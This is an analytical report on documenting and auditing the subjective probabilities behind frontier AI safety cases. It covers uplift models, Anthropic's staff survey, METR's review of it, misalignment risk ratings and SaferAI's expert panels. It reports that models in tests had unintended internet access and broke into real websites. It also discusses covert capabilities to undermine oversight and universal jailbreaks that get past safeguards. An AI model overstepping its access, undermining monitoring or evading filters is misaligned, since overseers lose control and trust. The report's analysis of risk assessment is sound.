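# Documenting and auditing the subjective probabilities in AI safety cases

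## What is a safety case, and where do judged probabilities enter it?

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that builds the system normally writes the case before a major decision, such as opening a plant or releasing a product, and other people check it before anyone acts on it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in the UK to the nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an older approach, in which companies showed that a product was safe by following specific design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because the rules gave companies little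 reason to examine the safety of the system as a whole. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the company gives them convincing reasons to think otherwise.

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has grown since 2024. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous ability generally needs a safety case before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends the idea to training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

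### Claims, evidence and the decision to release

A safety case argues for one main claim, for instance that releasing a model will not raise the expected yearly harm from cyberattacks above some limit. A claim is a statement that has to be true for the argument to work. The writers break the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and keep going until each is small enough to support directly with evidence, which is anything that gives a reviewer reason to believe a claim. Buhl and colleagues count test results, mathematical models, formal proofs, documents that set out company procedures, and expert surveys and interviews as evidence. The case must also state its scope: who will have access to the model, which safeguards will be running, and what changes would call for a new argument.

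Much of the argument in AI safety cases depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or a fuller safety argument. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists these thresholds first among the features the policies share. Developers tend to define them in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential, but leaves the reader to decide how much help is significant.

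That kind of help is called uplift, which here means a person's chance of causing harm with access to the AI system minus their chance without it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. In the narrower sense, uplift can be small even when the person is likely to succeed, because an expert who would probably have succeeded alone gains little from the system.

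Developers use safeguards to limit uplift. They may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, or ban accounts that keep making such requests. Mitigation efficacy is how much a safeguard reduces the chance or size of a harm. It depends on both the safeguard and who is trying to get past it. A filter that stops nearly every casual user may do little against someone who can spend six weeks trying to get around it.

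Before a release, the developer's staff test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the thresholds. If the model reaches none of them, the company can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, and expect it to stop working as models improve. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company has to argue from its safeguards. It hires a red team to try to break them, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument before the company makes a decision. At Google, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Its own experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive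 and a designated safety officer normally make the final judgment.

Work on a safety case should start well before release and continue after it. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, whereas engineers in older industries build the case from the first design decisions and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of choices its makers made throughout development, and the final tests are only one step.

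### Where judgment enters

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full argument for a hypothetical AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper lists the evidence under each claim, and in four places the only evidence listed is "Expert assessment".

Deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold already takes judgment. A test produces a score on a set of tasks, while the threshold concerns what people could do with the model in the real world. Someone has to judge what the score implies about the threshold, considering, for example, whether the tasks left out the hard practical steps or whether a more determined user would have got more out of the model than the testers did. Anthropic states that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations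 will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Next come the would-be attackers. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk with what they call an uplift model, which for any scenario computes

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the expected number of attempts in a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long such people are willing to keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The added risk is R with the safeguarded assistant on the market minus R without the assistant.

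Surveys of threat experts supply a, D, f(t) and the success curve without AI. After seeing the results of capability tests, the same experts estimate the curve for an assistant with no safeguards. The red team supplies only the extra time a person would need to get past the safeguards. Nobody keeps records of people who considered an attack and gave up, or of how long they took to do so, so it is hard to see where else most of these numbers could come from. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but hold that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

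The rate at which safeguards fail is probably the most measurable quantity in the case. Red-team members can spend hundreds of hours trying to get harmful requests answered, and the developer can plot their successes against the time they spent. But applying these results to real attackers requires several further claims. The red team must be at least as capable and motivated as the novices it stands in for. Its requests must resemble an attacker's, and the model must behave in the test as it will after release. A red team also cannot legally try some methods, such as certain ways around an identity check, and for those Clymer and colleagues fall back on expert adjustment. After release, far more people will look for weaknesses, and one of them may find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any question and that others can easily reuse.

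These estimates concern a particular pathway to harm, so the safety case also needs a claim that no other pathway matters. In the example, the claim is that the assistant can push risk above the limit only by helping novices along one named pathway. The evidence is expert assessment of the capability tests, but the experts designed those tests around threats they had already thought of. If the list of threats is incomplete, the calculated risk may be correct for the listed pathway and still far too low overall. I would not expect any amount of red-teaming on the listed pathway to reveal the missing threats.

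Finally, the argument depends on what the company's staff will do. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month of spotting the problem. In a simulation with example numbers, risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so one month would be soon enough. However, the evidence that staff will act in time is the written policy requiring them to, and practice can depart from policy for a long time. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, describes a lapse that lasted eleven months. A safety case should therefore include the probability that people will follow a procedure, as well as the probability that the filter works when it is on.

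How much a safety case relies on judgment depends on the risk it addresses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is now robust empirical evidence of some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, while evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### Probabilities that state a belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. Suppose an expert puts the probability that a certain model has crossed a threshold at 0.2. The number describes the expert's knowledge about that one model, which either has crossed the threshold or has not, rather than how often identical models cross it. A colleague who has read different evidence, or weighs the same evidence differently, may say 0.6 without making an arithmetic mistake.

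Disagreement between experts is awkward for a regulator, and disagreement in AI is wide. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its research plans on safety cases, it observed that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work. The probabilities a developer gets can therefore depend on which experts it asks.

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, along with their uncertainty and reasons. The organisers choose the experts and define the quantity precisely enough that everyone answers the same question (for example, "attempts per year by people with no relevant training" rather than "the level of threat"). They share the relevant evidence, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and record the reasoning. If they need a single figure, they also decide how to combine the answers. An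 elicited probability is a subjective probability obtained through such a procedure or a less formal survey. Readers cannot tell from the number alone whether it came from a two-day workshop or one person's quick guess.

Most elicited probabilities concern inputs, such as the failure rate of a filter, but the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expresses the degree of belief in the conclusion, or top claim, as a probability.

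A probability can reflect chance variation (aleatory uncertainty), lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), or both. If many thousands of starts have established that a pump fails once in every hundred, whether it will fail tomorrow is a matter of chance, and more testing will not help predict it. An engineer might give the same probability, 0.01, for a new pump design that has been started only twice, but that figure also reflects lack of knowledge, because the failure rate itself is in doubt and more tests would narrow it down.

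The difference matters when analysts add up many events. Clymer and colleagues assume that misuse attempts are independent of one another, and chance variation between independent attempts tends to even out as their number grows. But if the experts have misjudged how hard the safeguards are to evade, that error affects every attempt, so it does not even out.

### Two fields with longer experience

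Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the nuclear industry's method of estimating accident frequencies from chains of component failures and human errors. Analysts start with an event such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power, trace the sequences of further failures that could end in reactor damage, and attach a probability to each link. Pumps and valves fail often enough that analysts can take many of these probabilities from operating records. Records are thin or missing for very large earthquakes and for how a containment building would behave in a severe accident, so analysts ask experts for estimates. PRA is a useful comparison for AI because nuclear regulators also oversee decisions that rest partly on experts' estimates, and have had decades to work out what standards those estimates should meet.

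Health technology appraisal assesses whether a treatment's benefits justify its cost to a health system. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this for new medicines. A trial may have followed patients for two years, while the decision depends on how long they will live and what their care will cost over decades. Clinicians' estimates often supply the missing figures. Here too, a public body must base its decision partly on elicited numbers, and the company hoping for a favourable decision has usually built the model that contains them. An AI developer that writes its own safety case is in much the same position as that company.

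### An invented example

A small example will serve for later calculations. Its numbers are invented and describe no real model or threat. Each year 20 people attempt a serious misuse. Access to an AI system without safeguards would turn an attempt that would otherwise fail into a success with probability 0.05. The developer has installed safeguards, and these fail to stop such a person with probability b. The expected number of added events per year, meaning the long-run yearly average, is then

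20 × 0.05 × b = b.

The tolerated limit is 0.1 added events per year.

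## How do AI companies report these judgments today?

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate research and development (R&D). The company fears that AI able to do AI research could make progress extremely fast and bring many other dangers, and that a lead in automated research could upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D as "very low". The main evidence is a survey of 16 of the company's technical staff.

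### Why a survey carried the argument

Anthropic uses AI research, the field its staff know best, as an early proxy for other fields. It assumes that a model unable to automate AI research cannot automate robotics or weapons research either. It then compares the model with an entry-level researcher, which it calls an L4. A model that cannot replace one L4 is presumably a long way from replacing the whole research staff.

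Automated tests had made this easier to settle for earlier models. By February most of the tests were saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for the results to be very informative. Opus 4.6 was at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite. A second suite imitated projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on, and the company had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so the test could not rule out equivalence, but this does not show that the model can do the job. The suite's designer had set the threshold by judgment, so the argument already contained one subjective number before anybody sent out a questionnaire.

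Anthropic then asked the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It chose people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance, to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts. Some had used pre-final versions of the model. According to the report, none believed the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage itself through a week of ambiguous work and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

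Anthropic acknowledged in the 10 February 2026 entry of its policy change log that ruling out the threshold requires assessments "more subjective than we would like". For that reason, it had promised not to rely on them alone and to write a separate sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than the previous Opus.

Survey respondents also estimated how much the model raised people's productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Two weeks after that log entry, version 3.0 of the policy took effect, with a new threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Under the researcher-productivity reading, the median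 survey answer was already close to the threshold. Anthropic's reading is sensible, since people can write code twice as fast without the field advancing twice as fast. But nobody can check a yes-or-no judgment about a threshold without knowing which wording the judges were using.

### What METR found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines the argument claim by claim. METR graded each objection as minor, significant or critical, where "critical" meant severe enough for METR to reject the conclusion. It had no critical objections, but it had several significant ones to the survey and to what Anthropic inferred from it.

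The most damaging problem is with the answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If the developer in the invented example offered the same lowest answer when asking its staff for b, the chance that its safeguards fail, all of them could tick it. The expected number of added events could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 a year, which is too wide a range to show whether it is within the limit of 0.1. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

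METR also thought that the survey's wording might have nudged people towards low answers, though it graded this as minor. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is an AI safety level on Anthropic's scale, higher than the level of protection Opus 4.6 had), and the opening lines described staff's answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees therefore knew what was at stake for the company and could guess which answer it expected.

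Even so, five of the 16 at first gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Checking that people understood a question is good practice, but Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it would have missed any misreading in the opposite direction among the other 11. METR added that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure here, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

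One of the five never answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR called this a significant issue in its original review and proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It also noticed that the public report left out the word "modest", which the questionnaire had used to describe the scaffolding improvements. This made the result sound a little stronger than it was. Anthropic was expected to fix both points, so METR wrote a second version of the review that omitted them. METR (2026) advises readers to use the original.

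The small sample was another minor objection. If 16 people drawn at random from a large workforce all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of the workforce could still disagree (at the 95% confidence level). Anthropic did not draw its 16 at random. For comparison, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about their use of AI tools. A larger sample would measure staff's beliefs more precisely but would not make those beliefs more accurate. METR also doubted that staff's beliefs were accurate, citing its earlier trial of developer productivity, and was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used.

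METR raised two further objections that would apply even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is the first field in which automation would become dangerous. METR thought this likely but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI and expert performance across several fields. Second, METR pointed out that AI could cause the harms Anthropic describes without completely replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously. The survey question was about completely replacing a junior employee, so a confident "no" would not rule this out.

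METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Its own test results persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That use came after the release, so it could not have justified the decision to release. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion more than its method. The same method, applied to a more capable model, could lead to another report that wrongly finds the risk very low.

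### The terms of the review

METR could make most of these criticisms only because it saw unpublished material. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a private supplement containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI progress, and the survey questions with details of the follow-ups. The team could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. The public report describes the crucial question in a sentence, without the answer options, the title or the table heading, and gives the result as 16 out of 16 people saying no. Anthropic disclosed the missing answer in correspondence.

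As conditions of access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let Anthropic read the review before publication to remove sensitive information, though Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. In future reviews, METR wants companies to have only the right to make redactions.

The veto does not seem to have softened this review, which is blunt. The veto could have a larger effect on a series of reviews, because readers would see only the ones that companies approved, and those might be more favorable on average. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

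METR got better terms in a separate pilot study at about the same time. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside AI companies act against their developers' wishes. METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says the companies "had no editorial control".

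### Risk ratings in words

In the February report, Anthropic rated four kinds of catastrophic risk. It rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated R&D "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The company wrote that the probabilities of eventual danger from automated R&D are hard to assess and that it had no consensus on a figure.

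A rating in words can stay the same while the risk changes. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". The document includes a dated list of corrections, which an auditor would welcome. Three days after publication, Anthropic added a correction stating that its red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system.

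The next full report came out on 14 August. In it Anthropic broke the risk from misalignment into parts. Roughly, a model is misaligned when its output could be shaped by reasoning that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the 186 pages in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the central step, which is to factor each kind of risk into three terms:

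risk = P × H × U.

P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that the company's precautions fail to prevent. Anthropic applies these terms to misalignment it already has reason to believe exists and to two kinds it might have missed. The first, pervasive misalignment, would show up across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. The second, context-dependent misalignment, would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The ratings are as follows.

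| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Fraction not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for P and H together) | Low (same rating) | Low |

This improves on a single verdict, because a critic can now say which term looks wrong. But nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low". Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and without one a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

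The terms also depend on one another. Much of the argument relies on a claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that if the claim is true, P is 0.01 and U is 0.1, and that if it is false, P is 0.2 and U is 0.9. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that it is false. The average of P × U is then

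0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0189.

Averaging each term separately gives 0.029 for P and 0.18 for U. Their product is about 0.005, less than a third of the right answer. Assuming the claim is true gives 0.001. Nearly all the risk in this example comes from the unlikely case in which the claim is false.

Mowshowitz objects mainly that Anthropic bases the claim on having seen no evidence against it. By his account, models in one set of tests had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The episode weakens the argument that Anthropic would have noticed such evidence, although it did not involve a model hiding anything.

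Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but chose the higher one because it had become less certain. That is reasonable, but readers can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic's best guess of the risk doubled or stayed the same and became much less certain. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall rating, which includes that risk, could not be lower.

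The public learned about the disagreement behind the new rating from a review by one of Anthropic's own models, Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to check the draft for omissions. According to The Next Web, the review, which Anthropic published, disclosed that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Outsiders would still need the senior staff's individual estimates and reasons to know how much disagreement the final rating conceals.

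### Where numbers do appear

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic does give probability ranges for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, and gives the same range for the chance that an attempt succeeds. It puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Its overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

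Multiplying the three low ends gives 1 in 200,000, and multiplying the three high ends gives 1 in 500. Each is exactly a tenth of the corresponding overall figure, so the calculation appears to assume ten such groups. Mowshowitz asks how many groups there are, which matters as much as any of the percentages because doubling the number of groups roughly doubles the risk. He also considers the figure for use far too low, especially for accidents. A critic can dispute a particular number here and calculate how much changing it would alter the result, which isn't possible with the ratings for misalignment. The range is still very wide (the top is 400 times the bottom), and it covers the danger as a whole without showing how much a particular AI model adds to it.

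Anthropic was less confident about automated research in August than in February. Axios quotes its explanation that the most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In the company's newer test, CoBench, a model has to find the root cause of problems that staff had already solved. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Much as in February, the company is comparing a measured score with a threshold that somebody had to set by judgment.

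Staff opinion seems to have moved as well. In February, after the follow-ups, none of the 15 people who answered thought it more likely than not that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months. Mowshowitz reports that by August, substantial numbers of engineers were saying that models could potentially do so within several months. He gives no count, and "potentially" and "several months" are looser than the February wording, so the two results are hard to compare. Evidence for other fields can be even more limited, and the estimate that AI has sped up robotics research by 10% comes from a single interview.

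In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give such groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic based its "no" in August on a different threshold from its "no" in February, and the August evidence might well have led to a "yes" under the old wording.

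### An assumption nobody had written down

The August report also disclosed the contractor lapse mentioned earlier. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-misuse classifiers did not run on some traffic from human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. The Next Web reports that the lapse involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The fault also switched off the logging that might have revealed it.

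In the February report, Anthropic listed these classifiers among its main protections and described how it tested their performance when they were running. The tests did not measure coverage, meaning whether the classifiers were running everywhere, and Anthropic now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The error was to leave coverage out of the argument rather than to estimate it incorrectly.

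The invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the safeguards fail 5% of the time when they are on, and that a share c of dangerous attempts arrives through a channel where they are off. The overall chance of failure is then

b = 0.05 × (1 − c) + c.

When c is zero, b is 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.1. But b reaches the limit when c is about 0.053, so the case fails if just over one dangerous attempt in twenty comes through the uncovered channel, however carefully the red team measured the 5%. Here c is the channel's share of dangerous attempts, which may be larger or smaller than its share of all traffic.

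After finding the gap, Anthropic used a model to screen every message people had sent during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, and the review supports that judgment if the screening model missed few high-risk transcripts.

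Anthropic has nonetheless corrected its February rating for this category from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that the company also now thinks its safeguards are more likely to have other undiscovered gaps of this kind. This reasoning is sound because, although the eleven months probably did no harm, they are evidence of how often the company is wrong about its safeguards, including those nobody has rechecked yet.

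### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI appears to have handled doubt differently in a recent decision. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Under that standard, a 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold is ample reason to wait. In Anthropic's February survey, an employee who saw a 40% chance would have been counted as saying that the model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic also described its overall task as ruling the capability out, so the two companies may have similar standards in principle, but its survey question would not have revealed that employee's doubt.

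For Google DeepMind's models, the internal governance body described earlier makes the decision. Knowing who decides is useful, but it does not let an outsider check a decision. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's survey by reading the questionnaire and asking what had happened to particular answers, and a reviewer of Google's or OpenAI's threshold decisions would need the same kind of material.

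## How do researchers turn expert judgment into AI risk estimates?

Anthropic's February survey asked staff for a single yes-or-no answer about a whole threshold. Other researchers break the path to harm into parts, ask experts for a number and a range for each part, and calculate an overall estimate. That estimate still depends on judgment, but a critic can see and dispute each judgment separately.

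SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published the most detailed attempt to turn expert judgment into AI risk estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its fullest example is ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment.

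### From a scenario to a number

Researchers first choose scenarios. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 combinations. The team narrowed these down by considering past incidents, plausibility and how much AI might help. In the main ransomware scenario, a criminal group of middling ability attacks a small company.

The team then splits the scenario into factors. The expected damage per year is

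R = N × A × P × D,

where N is the number of groups, A is the number of attempts each group makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage when it does. Separating N from A is useful because AI might draw new groups into crime, or it might let existing groups work faster. P is itself a product. An attack has several steps, such as getting into the network and moving between machines, and the team assumes that the attack fails if any step fails. So

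P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where each p is the chance of completing a step, given that the attackers completed the one before.

Researchers also have to judge how finely to split an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI ability. But two experts may imagine different ways of doing the same step, and their combined estimates may then describe an attack that neither had in mind. A list of steps also leaves out routes that an expert thinking about the whole attack might have allowed for.

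SaferAI next estimates a baseline value for every factor, assuming a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. It takes these figures mostly from records of past attacks and has a specialist review them. The records are incomplete because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. To test the review process, the team sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. Companies could easily copy this test, although one reviewer's success is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

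For the fourth step, the team looked for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems) that might indicate how much a model would help an attacker. It examined more than twenty and chose two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. The hardest task a model can reliably solve serves as a measure of its ability.

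Experts supply the link between that measure and the risk. Researchers typically ask them how likely attackers with full access to an AI system are to complete a given step, if a particular task is the hardest the system can solve. Once the experts have answered for all five tasks, an analyst can use a new model's benchmark score to look up the estimate without consulting the experts again. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that a given score means the same thing for the new model as for the models the experts had in mind.

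The last step is a simulation. The team first fits a probability distribution to each expert's answer to each question. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

Taking all the values in one run from the same expert can change the estimate considerably. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each a 20% chance of success while another gives each 80%. Averaging the experts first gives 50% for each step and 25% for the whole attack. Keeping them separate gives 4% and 64% for the whole attack, which average 34%. The second method is better because it reflects that the expert who worries about one step also worries about the other. SaferAI's calculation still omits some connections, such as the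 likelihood that an easier attack would attract more criminals.

### The ransomware panel

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in the small-company ransomware scenario, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers and the reasons for them, the experts privately revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the others' answers and reasoning between rounds.

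For every question, each expert gave four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two bounds. An expert might say that a step has a 5% to 30% chance of success, most likely 15%, and be 80% confident in that range. Experts tend to be overconfident when asked for a range at a fixed level of confidence, and letting them choose the level is supposed to reduce this.

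The scenario had ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate required four numbers, for a total of 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) led a discussion between the two rounds. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

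The experts expected more capable AI systems to cause more damage, but they were also less certain how much damage those systems would cause. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 1.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation between the two averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some experts' ranges hardly reflected how unusual their views were. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. These could be real opinions or mistakes, and a reader would need the experts' written reasons to tell which.

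The estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This may be because BountyBench's tasks are more relevant to real attacks, or because the five tasks SaferAI picked from it cover a wider range of difficulty. If the second explanation is right, part of the estimated rise in risk comes from the choice of tasks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. In the other two it was lower, partly because of how the estimators expressed their uncertainty. Language models, rather than people, supplied the AI estimates for those two scenarios, and they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution with mean

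μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a and b are the ends of the fitted range and m is the most likely value. Suppose the most likely damage is $5 million and the range runs from $1 million to $100 million. The mean is then about $20 million. If an estimator keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $3 million and $8 million, the mean falls to about $5 million. The calculated risk has dropped by three quarters, although nobody has given a reason to expect less damage.

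Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their calculation also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so it estimates how dangerous the model could be without safeguards. A company writing a safety case would not learn from it how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

### Many small questions or one large one

A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that splitting the problem into factors makes the estimate more accurate. The commenter suggested showing cybersecurity experts the AI model, telling them everything known about what it can do, and asking them directly for the yearly risk. The experts could then use evidence that benchmark scores leave out and allow for a sudden jump in the number of attacks, which a simple product of factors would miss. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, agreed that the risk models' biggest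 drawback is probably that they are static, but was not confident that a coarser approach would do better.

Some studies collect estimates of the final outcome. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, when respondents assumed that a certain AI capability had become widely available, their median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collects similar estimates for epidemics.

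The two approaches are easy to combine, because a panel that has answered 50 detailed questions could answer one more about the total. If the direct answer were ten times the calculated one, the organisers would know that either the calculation had left something out or the experts had not thought through what their detailed estimates implied. The commenter, too, wanted experts to explain their predictions, to make them easier to audit.

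### How red-team results become a risk estimate

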